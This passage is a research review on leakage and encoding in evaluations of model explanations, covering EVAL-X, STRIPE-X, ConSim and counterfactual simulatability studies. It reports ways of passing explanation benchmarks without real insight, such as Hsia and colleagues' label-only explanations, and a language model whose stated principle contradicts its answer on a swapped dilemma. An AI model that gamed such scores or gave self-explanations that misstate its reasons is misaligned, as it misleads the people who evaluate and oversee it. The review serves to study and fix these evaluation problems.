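Puli and colleagues define encoding as a dependence between the label and $E_v$ once the values $x_v=a$ are known, for explanations that occur with nonzero probability. They show that encoding occurs only if the values shown don't determine which features the explainer shows, and the label's probability depends on whether the explainer shows those features. Both conditions hold for the coins. When coin A is heads, the explainer may or may not show it, and the label is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

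For an explainer that sees only the input, the two definitions are equivalent. Puli and colleagues leave explainers that also see the label to future work, so strictly their definition doesn't cover the coin example. It does cover the example if we add a third feature that always equals the label, which the explainer reads but never includes in its explanation.

The table compares the probabilities that the definitions use. In the clinic, the explainer shows the blood test unless only the scan supports the model's prediction, so a reader who knows this rule and is shown a positive scan can infer that the blood test was negative.

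| Case | Probability from the whole input | From the value shown | From the value and the explainer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label is 1, explainer shows coin A | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Patient is ill, explainer shows the positive scan | 50% | 80% | 50% |

*Don't be fooled* compares the value shown with the whole input, so it finds a problem only in the clinic case. The 2024 definitions compare the value shown with the value plus the choice, and find a problem in both cases. EVAL-X uses only the value shown, so it correctly ignores the coin code but also leaves the 80% uncorrected.

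Oosterhuis and colleagues also define feature leakage, in which the explainer's choice of what to show reveals something about a feature it didn't show. Suppose the explainer ignores the label and shows coin A whenever coin B lands heads, and coin B otherwise. A reader who sees coin A can then infer that coin B landed heads. This is feature leakage but not encoding, because neither coin gives any information about the label.

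They prove that an explainer avoids both kinds of leakage only if the probability of showing a set of features depends on nothing but the values of those features. Their method, SUWR, meets this condition by choosing features step by step, basing each choice only on features it has already chosen and never dropping one.

### A penalty for encoding

Puli and colleagues show that EVAL-X can still prefer an explainer that encodes. In their example, the input is three fair coins. If coin C lands heads, the label matches coin A 90% of the time, and if C lands tails, it matches coin B 90% of the time. An explainer that shows only the coin C points to has encoded the value of C in its choice. They propose a score called STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for this:

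$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;y\mid x_v=a)\big]$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much a reader who knows the values shown can learn about the label from the explainer's choice. It is zero only for explainers that don't encode. The scores below follow from the rules of the example and $\alpha = 20$, the value Puli and colleagues used in their experiments.

| What the explainer shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
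|---|---|---|---|
| Coin C and the coin it points to | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that C points to | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always coin C alone | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X gives the best score to the complete explanation, and Puli and colleagues prove that an explainer with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if explanations can show only one coin, the encoding explainer scores higher than the one that always shows C. Subtracting a large enough penalty for encoding puts every explainer that encodes below every one that doesn't.

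That ordering is severe because it ranks showing coin C alone, which gives no information about the label, above showing the coin that usually matches the label. A person who wants to know which coin mattered would surely prefer the encoding explanation. The ranking makes more sense for someone who wants to be sure that the explanation hides nothing that affected it.

Puli and colleagues found the same pattern in highlights from Llama 3, a 2024 language model. They wrote artificial reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked Llama 3 to judge the sentiment toward the movie and select the important words, including every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the movie but left out the sentence that determined which adjective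 that was. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the −0.69 that an explainer can always get by showing something uninformative.

Many people would probably also highlight only "hollow", and under this definition their highlights would encode too. An explanation can therefore get a bad STRIPE-X score without being a trick. A bad score means that a reader would wrongly conclude that the other sentence didn't matter.

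These scores are exact only because the rules of the coin example are known. For real images or text, nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers must train one model to estimate the label from the features shown and another to estimate the explainer's choice. In an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, the best explanation that didn't encode should have had no penalty, but it scored −0.34 on EVAL-X and −0.38 on STRIPE-X. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can mislead. Encoding can therefore be defined without a simulator, but measuring it in practice always depends on models that could be wrong.

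### Passing EVAL-X with only the predicted label

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) tried to get good EVAL-X scores with explanations that reveal nothing about the task model except its prediction. They used a BERT classifier that was 92.5% accurate on movie reviews. From the training reviews, they calculated how much more often each token (a word or part of one) appears under one gold label than under the other. They then explained each prediction by taking the tokens in the review that most favored the predicted label, without using any information about how the classifier reached that prediction.

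Jethani and colleagues said that a sharp drop in accuracy under EVAL-X indicates encoding, and Hsia and colleagues took a sharp drop to mean one of more than 10%.

| Tokens shown | Accuracy with EVAL-X | Drop from 92.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 31.0 points |
| 5 | 77.6% | 14.9 points |
| 10 | 83.7% | 8.8 points |
| 20 | 89.4% | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 92.4% | 0.1 points |

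The explanations pass at 10 tokens or more, and pass clearly at 20 or more. The result at 10 is close because accuracy varied by about 5 points between evaluators trained with different random seeds, so some would have flagged the explanations.

Their other method searches for tokens that lead the evaluator to the predicted label. With access to the evaluator, one token is enough to match the classifier's accuracy exactly. Without access, they trained four imitations of the evaluator and let them vote on the tokens. They counted these explanations as passing on accuracy from 50 tokens up. The evaluator was right 83.0% of the time with 50 tokens and 91.0% with 100.

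In both the token-counting explanations and the clinic example, the explainer starts with a verdict and picks evidence that supports it. Because that evidence does tend to go with the verdict, an evaluator that looks only at values has no basis for marking the explanation down. In the clinic, a doctor who sees only the test that supports the model's prediction is right 80% of the time, the same as with both tests.

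The log probability does drop, from −0.37 to −0.50, because the doctor is too confident whenever the tests disagree. The proof that the best EVAL-X score rules out encoding applies to the log-probability version of the score. Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, which depends on how the evaluator ranks the reviews. Neither reflects whether the evaluator's probabilities are right. Their results are strong evidence against using those two measures to rule out encoding, but they don't contradict the proof.

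### What carries over to free text

The definitions apply directly when a language model explains itself by quoting parts of its input, as Llama 3 did. They are harder to apply to a rationale in the model's own words, because the model didn't choose from a fixed set of features. The definitions require a value that exists whether or not the explainer shows it, such as how coin A landed, but a sentence in a rationale doesn't exist until the model writes it. It is also hard to train an evaluator on random selections, because nobody can list the possible rationales and pick from them at random.

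The warning about one-sided evidence does carry over, because a rationalizing model can produce a rationale with only the evidence for its label and leave the reader too confident. To check for this, a researcher could compare the label's probability given the rationale with its probability given the whole input, although a model would again have to estimate both.

Encoding has a rough parallel in rationales that state something true but irrelevant by itself. "A girl is not a boy" is true whatever the label of an SNLI pair, so a reader can infer "contradiction" only from the annotator's choice to write it. However, an ideal reader with the full input would learn nothing from any general truth, including "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it", so by this standard every sound general argument would count as encoding. Separating sound arguments from encoding requires saying what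 a less-than-ideal reader could work out from the argument, which brings back the simulator.

"The answer is C" poses the opposite problem. It states the label, so the explainer's choice of those words reveals nothing more to a reader who takes them literally. If the encoding definition were extended to text, this explanation would therefore probably not count as encoding. Highlights rarely have this problem because the input usually doesn't contain the label.

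The factors that a model names in a free-text explanation can serve as a fixed set of features. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) does this for factors that a language model cites and ranks. It calls a factor necessary if changing it changes the output, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the other changeable information preserves the output. This tests whether the model named the right factors, but it doesn't address leakage, and it works only for inputs that divide into separate factors.

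*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026), which the ICML conference lists as *Sufficiency is Relative*, comes closer to a general definition. It extends sufficiency from highlights to any kind of explanation. An explanation is sufficient if it contains enough information to account for how the model produced its output. The researchers prove that whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which inputs one considers possible. They have the language model generate alternative inputs from its own explanation, so that the model's beliefs determine those inputs.

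This replaces an outside simulator with the model being explained, so there is no need to decide whose guesses should count. But sufficiency measures whether an explanation contains enough information, and a stated label does. Given "The answer is C", a model would probably generate other questions whose answer is C and then answer C to them, so the restatement would look sufficient.

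## Does keeping explanations away from the test inputs remove leakage?

A simulator that never sees an explanation of its test input can't copy the label from one, but it can still predict the label without learning why the task model chose it. Studies from 2025 and 2026, mostly with language models as simulators, found two ways this happens. Explanations of other inputs can reveal what the labels mean, and the simulator can predict the task model's answer from the model's answer to a similar input.

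### The ConSim test and its replication

ConSim (Antonin Poché, Alon Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) is a test that scores concept-based explanations of text classifiers. A concept-based method splits a classifier's internal activations into directions, called concepts, and describes each one, usually by listing the words that activate it most. It then estimates how much each concept counts for or against each class.

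In the learning phase, the simulator, a language model, reads a description of the task and, in most versions of the test, 20 texts with the classifier's labels. It may also see the main concepts for each class, or the concepts behind each of the 20 labels. It then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts, which come without explanations. The classifier labels half of the 40 texts correctly.

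In 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated the test on six datasets with four simulators (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B) and added two kinds of explanation, word-importance scores and free-text rationales. The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as before, but the replication showed two ways a simulator can score well without learning anything about the classifier.

### Simulators that classify the texts themselves

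When the prompt contains the real class names, the simulator can classify the texts itself. This is how simulators given only the task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. Always giving the gold label would score 50%, so these simulators must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Some texts are probably misleading enough to fool both models, and some gold labels are probably wrong. The choice of classes would add to this effect, because for two of the datasets the researchers picked groups that the classifier often confuses, such as dentists, physicians and surgeons.

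Explanations added little. For three of the simulators, concept explanations generally raised the score by one to three points. Word-importance scores helped only Qwen significantly, and rationales helped none of the three. Llama, the weakest simulator, did worse with explanations. Each simulator's predictions mostly stayed the same across prompts, with 77% to 90% agreement between any two versions of the prompt.

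The results on IMDb movie reviews show most clearly that the simulators were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier. With only the class names, all four matched the gold label more than 90% of the time, but they matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time across all versions of the prompt.

Even the quality of the concepts barely mattered. For the class "dentist", one method's main concept contained words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another's was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", which it listed as counting against the class. Both methods averaged 71.2% on the group of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

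Poché and colleagues propose the shortcut hypothesis, that simulators rely mainly on what they already know about the task. They add that their results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations, which may also have contained little useful information. The largest gains came on GoEmotions, where the simulator has to separate labels as close as anger and annoyance. That fits the hypothesis, because prior knowledge helps less when classes are hard to tell apart.

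### How the word "surgeon" beats every real explanation

ConSim's remedy is to hide the class names. Suppose a classifier sorts biographies into surgeons, dentists and physicians, and the test calls these Class 0, Class 1 and Class 2. One test biography describes someone who replaces hips.

1. A simulator with no examples and no explanations recognizes a surgeon, but doesn't know which label means "surgeon". It has a one in three chance of guessing correctly.
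2. With 20 labeled examples, it can try to work out what each label means. This is harder than it sounds, because the classifier got about half of the examples wrong.
3. An explanation then states that the main concept for Class 0 is "surgeon".
4. The simulator answers "Class 0".

The simulator has learned nothing from the explanation about how the classifier recognizes surgeons. If the classifier had mistaken this surgeon for a physician, the simulator would still have answered "Class 0" and been wrong.

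Poché and colleagues built a baseline that treats each class as its own concept. When the class names were hidden, it beat every real method. With Qwen as the simulator, it scored 13.8 points above the prompts without explanations and 2.2 points above the best real method, a sparse autoencoder. When the names were visible, it scored within 0.2 points of the prompts without explanations.

An explanation such as "The answer is C" earns no credit if the baseline simulator already has the labels of the explained examples. In the hidden-name version, the baseline simulator is given the class number of each example, such as Class 0, but not the class name. The name helps with every test text, so an explanation that only restates the label earns credit even though no test text has an explanation.

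Real explanations can leak the names in the same way. A concept made up of "Dentistry" and "teeth" identifies the dentists almost as clearly as the word "dentist". Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't help much, because synonyms would still identify the classes. The sparse autoencoder's gain with hidden names was about 11.6 points, far more than concept explanations achieved with visible names. Without the naming baseline, a researcher could easily have taken this gain as proof that the autoencoder's concepts describe the classifier well.

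Poché and colleagues recommend always including a baseline that leaks the label. They also suggest using several simulators, preferably strong ones, and reporting the results for each. They advise running enough random seeds for stable estimates and reporting effect sizes as well as significance. They also recommend using new or difficult tasks and including more of the classifier's mistakes.

The last suggestion could create another shortcut on tasks with two classes. If the classifier were wrong on 80% of the texts, a simulator that noticed this in the learning examples could predict the opposite of the gold label every time and score 80%. The leaking baseline seems the most useful of the recommendations, since it takes little effort and gives a real explanation a definite score to beat.

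The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters, did not reason before answering, and had almost certainly seen these kinds of tasks in training. The results therefore don't establish how a current frontier model would score.

### When the first answer predicts the second

In counterfactual simulation, a simulator can sometimes guess the task model's answer to the changed input from its answer to the first. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a 60-year-old man, and the changed input differs only in his cholesterol. "Heart disease" is a good guess for the second answer, regardless of the explanation.

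An explanation can still leak the model's answer to the first input, which matters if the baseline simulator doesn't see that answer. Suppose the model gives the same answer to the first input and the test input 75% of the time. A simulator that knows the first answer can repeat it and be right 75% of the time, while one that doesn't might be right only 50% of the time. An explanation that merely states "This patient has heart disease" would then appear to raise accuracy by 25 percentage points.

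Mayne and colleagues avoid this by showing the first answer with and without the explanation, as do Hong and Roth in both of their 2026 studies.

Showing the simulator the model's first answer is a full safeguard only if the simulator uses it well, and the simulators in Mayne and colleagues' study often didn't. Without the explanation, they frequently predicted that the model would change its answer when it didn't. The table gives each simulator's accuracy and how often it predicted a change on inputs where the model's answer stayed the same.

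| Simulator | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | False changes without explanation | False changes with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

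Much of the gain could come from correcting this habit. If the task models kept their answers on about two thirds of the changed inputs, the drop in false predictions of change would account for all of the gain for Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 mini. The explanations would then not have helped, on balance, on the inputs where the model did change its answer.

An explanation can correct the habit for a good reason. If a model explains that it relied on the patient's chest pain, a simulator learns that a change in cholesterol probably won't matter. But a confident defense of the first answer might also persuade a simulator to stick with it, even without giving a usable reason. Mayne and colleagues raise the possibility that any plausible explanation could anchor a simulator in this way.

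To test whether the gain depended on explanations being the model's own, the study swapped in other models' explanations, which kept about nine tenths of the normalized gain. The advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5, and it is the best evidence in the study that explanations contain something specific to the model. The nine tenths that remained after the swap could come from anchoring, sensible reasons that any model would give, or both.

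The stronger simulators, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, also benefited less. They closed a little under a quarter of the gap between their baseline and perfect prediction, compared with about a third for the other three. The comparison is rough because these two made only about a sixth as many predictions as the others, but it suggests that part of the reported gain of 3.8 to 10.8 points depends on simulators using the first answer badly.

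Mayne and colleagues kept the changed inputs close to the original but chose ones with a mix of gold labels, so repeating the first answer works less well. They report the same conclusions with other maximum distances and with an alternative to the baseline.

Randomness in the task models' answers explains only part of why the explanations fell short of perfect prediction. A model can give different answers to the same question, so no simulator could predict every answer correctly. With Qwen3-32B as the task model, a simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of 77.8%, while the explanations achieved 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%.

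The normalized gain also varied widely between datasets. It was 42.8% on diabetes diagnosis and 6.0% on Moral Machines, a set of dilemmas about whom a car should hit. On these dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B made the simulators worse, with a normalized gain of −30.4%.

One dilemma shows what the changed input adds to the test. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that because the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men, despite that principle. The explanation fits the first answer, so a test on the first input alone would probably have rated it highly. Between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five simulators to the wrong prediction.

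### Follow-up questions and simulators that decline to guess

Hong and Roth's January study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. Every explanation had to end with "So the answer is" and the answer, so all of them leaked the first label. The baseline also included that label, so the last sentence of the explanation added no information for the simulator.

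The first answer could still help predict the answer to the follow-up question. Hong and Roth generated some of the follow-ups with a prompt in the style of Yanda Chen and colleagues, which asked a language model for a question whose answer it could guess from the first answer. They made the rest by editing the original question. The table shows how often the task model kept its first answer, and how accurately people predicted GPT-4's answers.

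| How the follow-up differs | Answer unchanged | People without explanation | People with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 50.3% | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | 47.5% | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 48.3% | 58% | 58% |
| Adds an "if" meant to flip the answer | 46.6% | 36% | 40% |
| Adds background facts | 65.1% | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a word with a synonym or broader term | 59.9% | 76% | 80% |
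| Replaces a word such as "all" with "some" | 60.3% | 82% | 84% |

The first column covers the full set of questions and the other two cover only the 50 original questions in the study with people, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. But people did best on the three kinds of follow-up where the answer changed least often. The instructions listed predicting the same answer to a similar question as a typical way to decide. This strategy doesn't inflate the explanation gain, because the baseline includes the first answer. People scored close to chance on the questions written to be guessable from the first answer.

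The gains for language models were much larger, about 15 points for a strong simulator and 30 for a weak one, and need a different correction. Hong and Roth let these simulators decline to guess and counted each refusal as an error. The scores below are for follow-ups by GPT-4, with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning as the explanation.

| Simulator | Explanation | Questions attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | Accuracy overall |
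|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Without | 56.6% | 84.3% | 47.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | With | 91.4% | 88.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Without | 76.8% | 86.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | With | 91.9% | 88.1% | 80.9% |

The explanations mainly led the simulators to answer more questions. If a coin toss had decided each question a simulator declined, the gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33 for GPT-3.5, and about 7 instead of 15 for GPT-4.1. People, who had to answer every question, gained only 2 points. The extra answers still count in the explanations' favor, because the simulators stayed accurate on questions they had previously declined as too uncertain. But overall accuracy combines gains from more frequent guessing with gains in knowledge.

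### Explanations that quote the passage

In June, Hong and Roth compared kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They used SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages in which some questions can't be answered from the passage. They paired questions about the same passage. GPT-5 mini was given a model's answer to the first question, with or without an explanation, and had to predict the model's answer to the second.

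The simulator may not have seen the passage. Hong and Roth say the simulator's input includes the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, an explanation that quotes the passage gives the simulator text it would not otherwise have. The simulator could then use the quotation to answer the second question itself, without learning anything about the model.

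Their second test trains a student model, as Pruthi and colleagues did, and always gives it the passage, so quoting the passage in an explanation adds nothing. The table shows the gain in exact matches with the task model's answer, in percentage points, for two of the three task models.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B, shown to simulator | Llama 3 8B, used to train student | Mistral 7B, shown to simulator | Mistral 7B, used to train student |
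|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |

The explanation that quotes the most influential sentence scored well when the simulator could read it, but it had no value for training a student. This would be expected if the simulator was using the quoted sentence as a piece of the passage. It could also mean that a 3-billion-parameter student can't learn much from a list of important sentences. A random sentence from the passage raised the simulator's score by only 4.5 points for Llama, so the choice of sentence mattered. But the sentence that answers the first question is also more likely than a random one to answer a closely related second question.

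Their example of a successful explanation suggests how close the two questions can be. The second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the explanation, the simulator predicted that the model would answer 1890. The explanation included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and with this explanation the simulator correctly predicted that the model would find no answer. Since the explanation is supposed to be for the first answer, the first question was presumably also about the Office of Eastern Medicine. If so, the explanation for the first question almost directly stated the answer to the second.

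Step-by-step reasoning also helped the simulator when it came from a model other than the one being predicted. When predicting Llama's answers, the simulator gained 24.0 points from Llama's reasoning, 22.8 from Qwen's and 19.0 from Mistral's. Across all three task models, another model's reasoning gave 79% to 98% of the gain from the model's own. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information about the particular model, much as Mayne and colleagues found with larger models. Hong and Roth also argue that leakage alone can't easily explain why step-by-step reasoning helped to train students. That seems right, but the result was 15.3 points for Llama and only 3.3 for Mistral, so it's hard to say how much a student learns from reasoning in general.

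### Training a model to be predictable

Leakage matters more once researchers train on the simulatability score, because a model trained to raise the score will learn any easy way to do so. In a summary of their paper posted on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues call simulatability a natural training objective and cite Hase and Potts (2026) as progress in that direction.

Hase and Potts compare their results with those of a simulator that sees the original answer but not the reasoning, rather than penalizing leakage. This comparison catches reasoning that only restates the answer, and it also guards against a model that has only become easier to predict. In the extreme case, if a model answered "yes" to everything, a simulator would predict it perfectly with or without the reasoning, so the comparison would show no gain. The comparison revealed a milder form of this problem on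 two datasets, where general changes to the question made the answers more predictable but the reasoning no more helpful.

Leakage is less of a problem in the experiments that added a cue to the question. The score there depends partly on catching cases where the cue changed the model's answer, and a simulator that repeats the first answer catches none of them. On SNLI, the share of these cases caught rose from 12% to 87%, which is much stronger evidence that training improved the reasoning than the 2-point gain from general changes.
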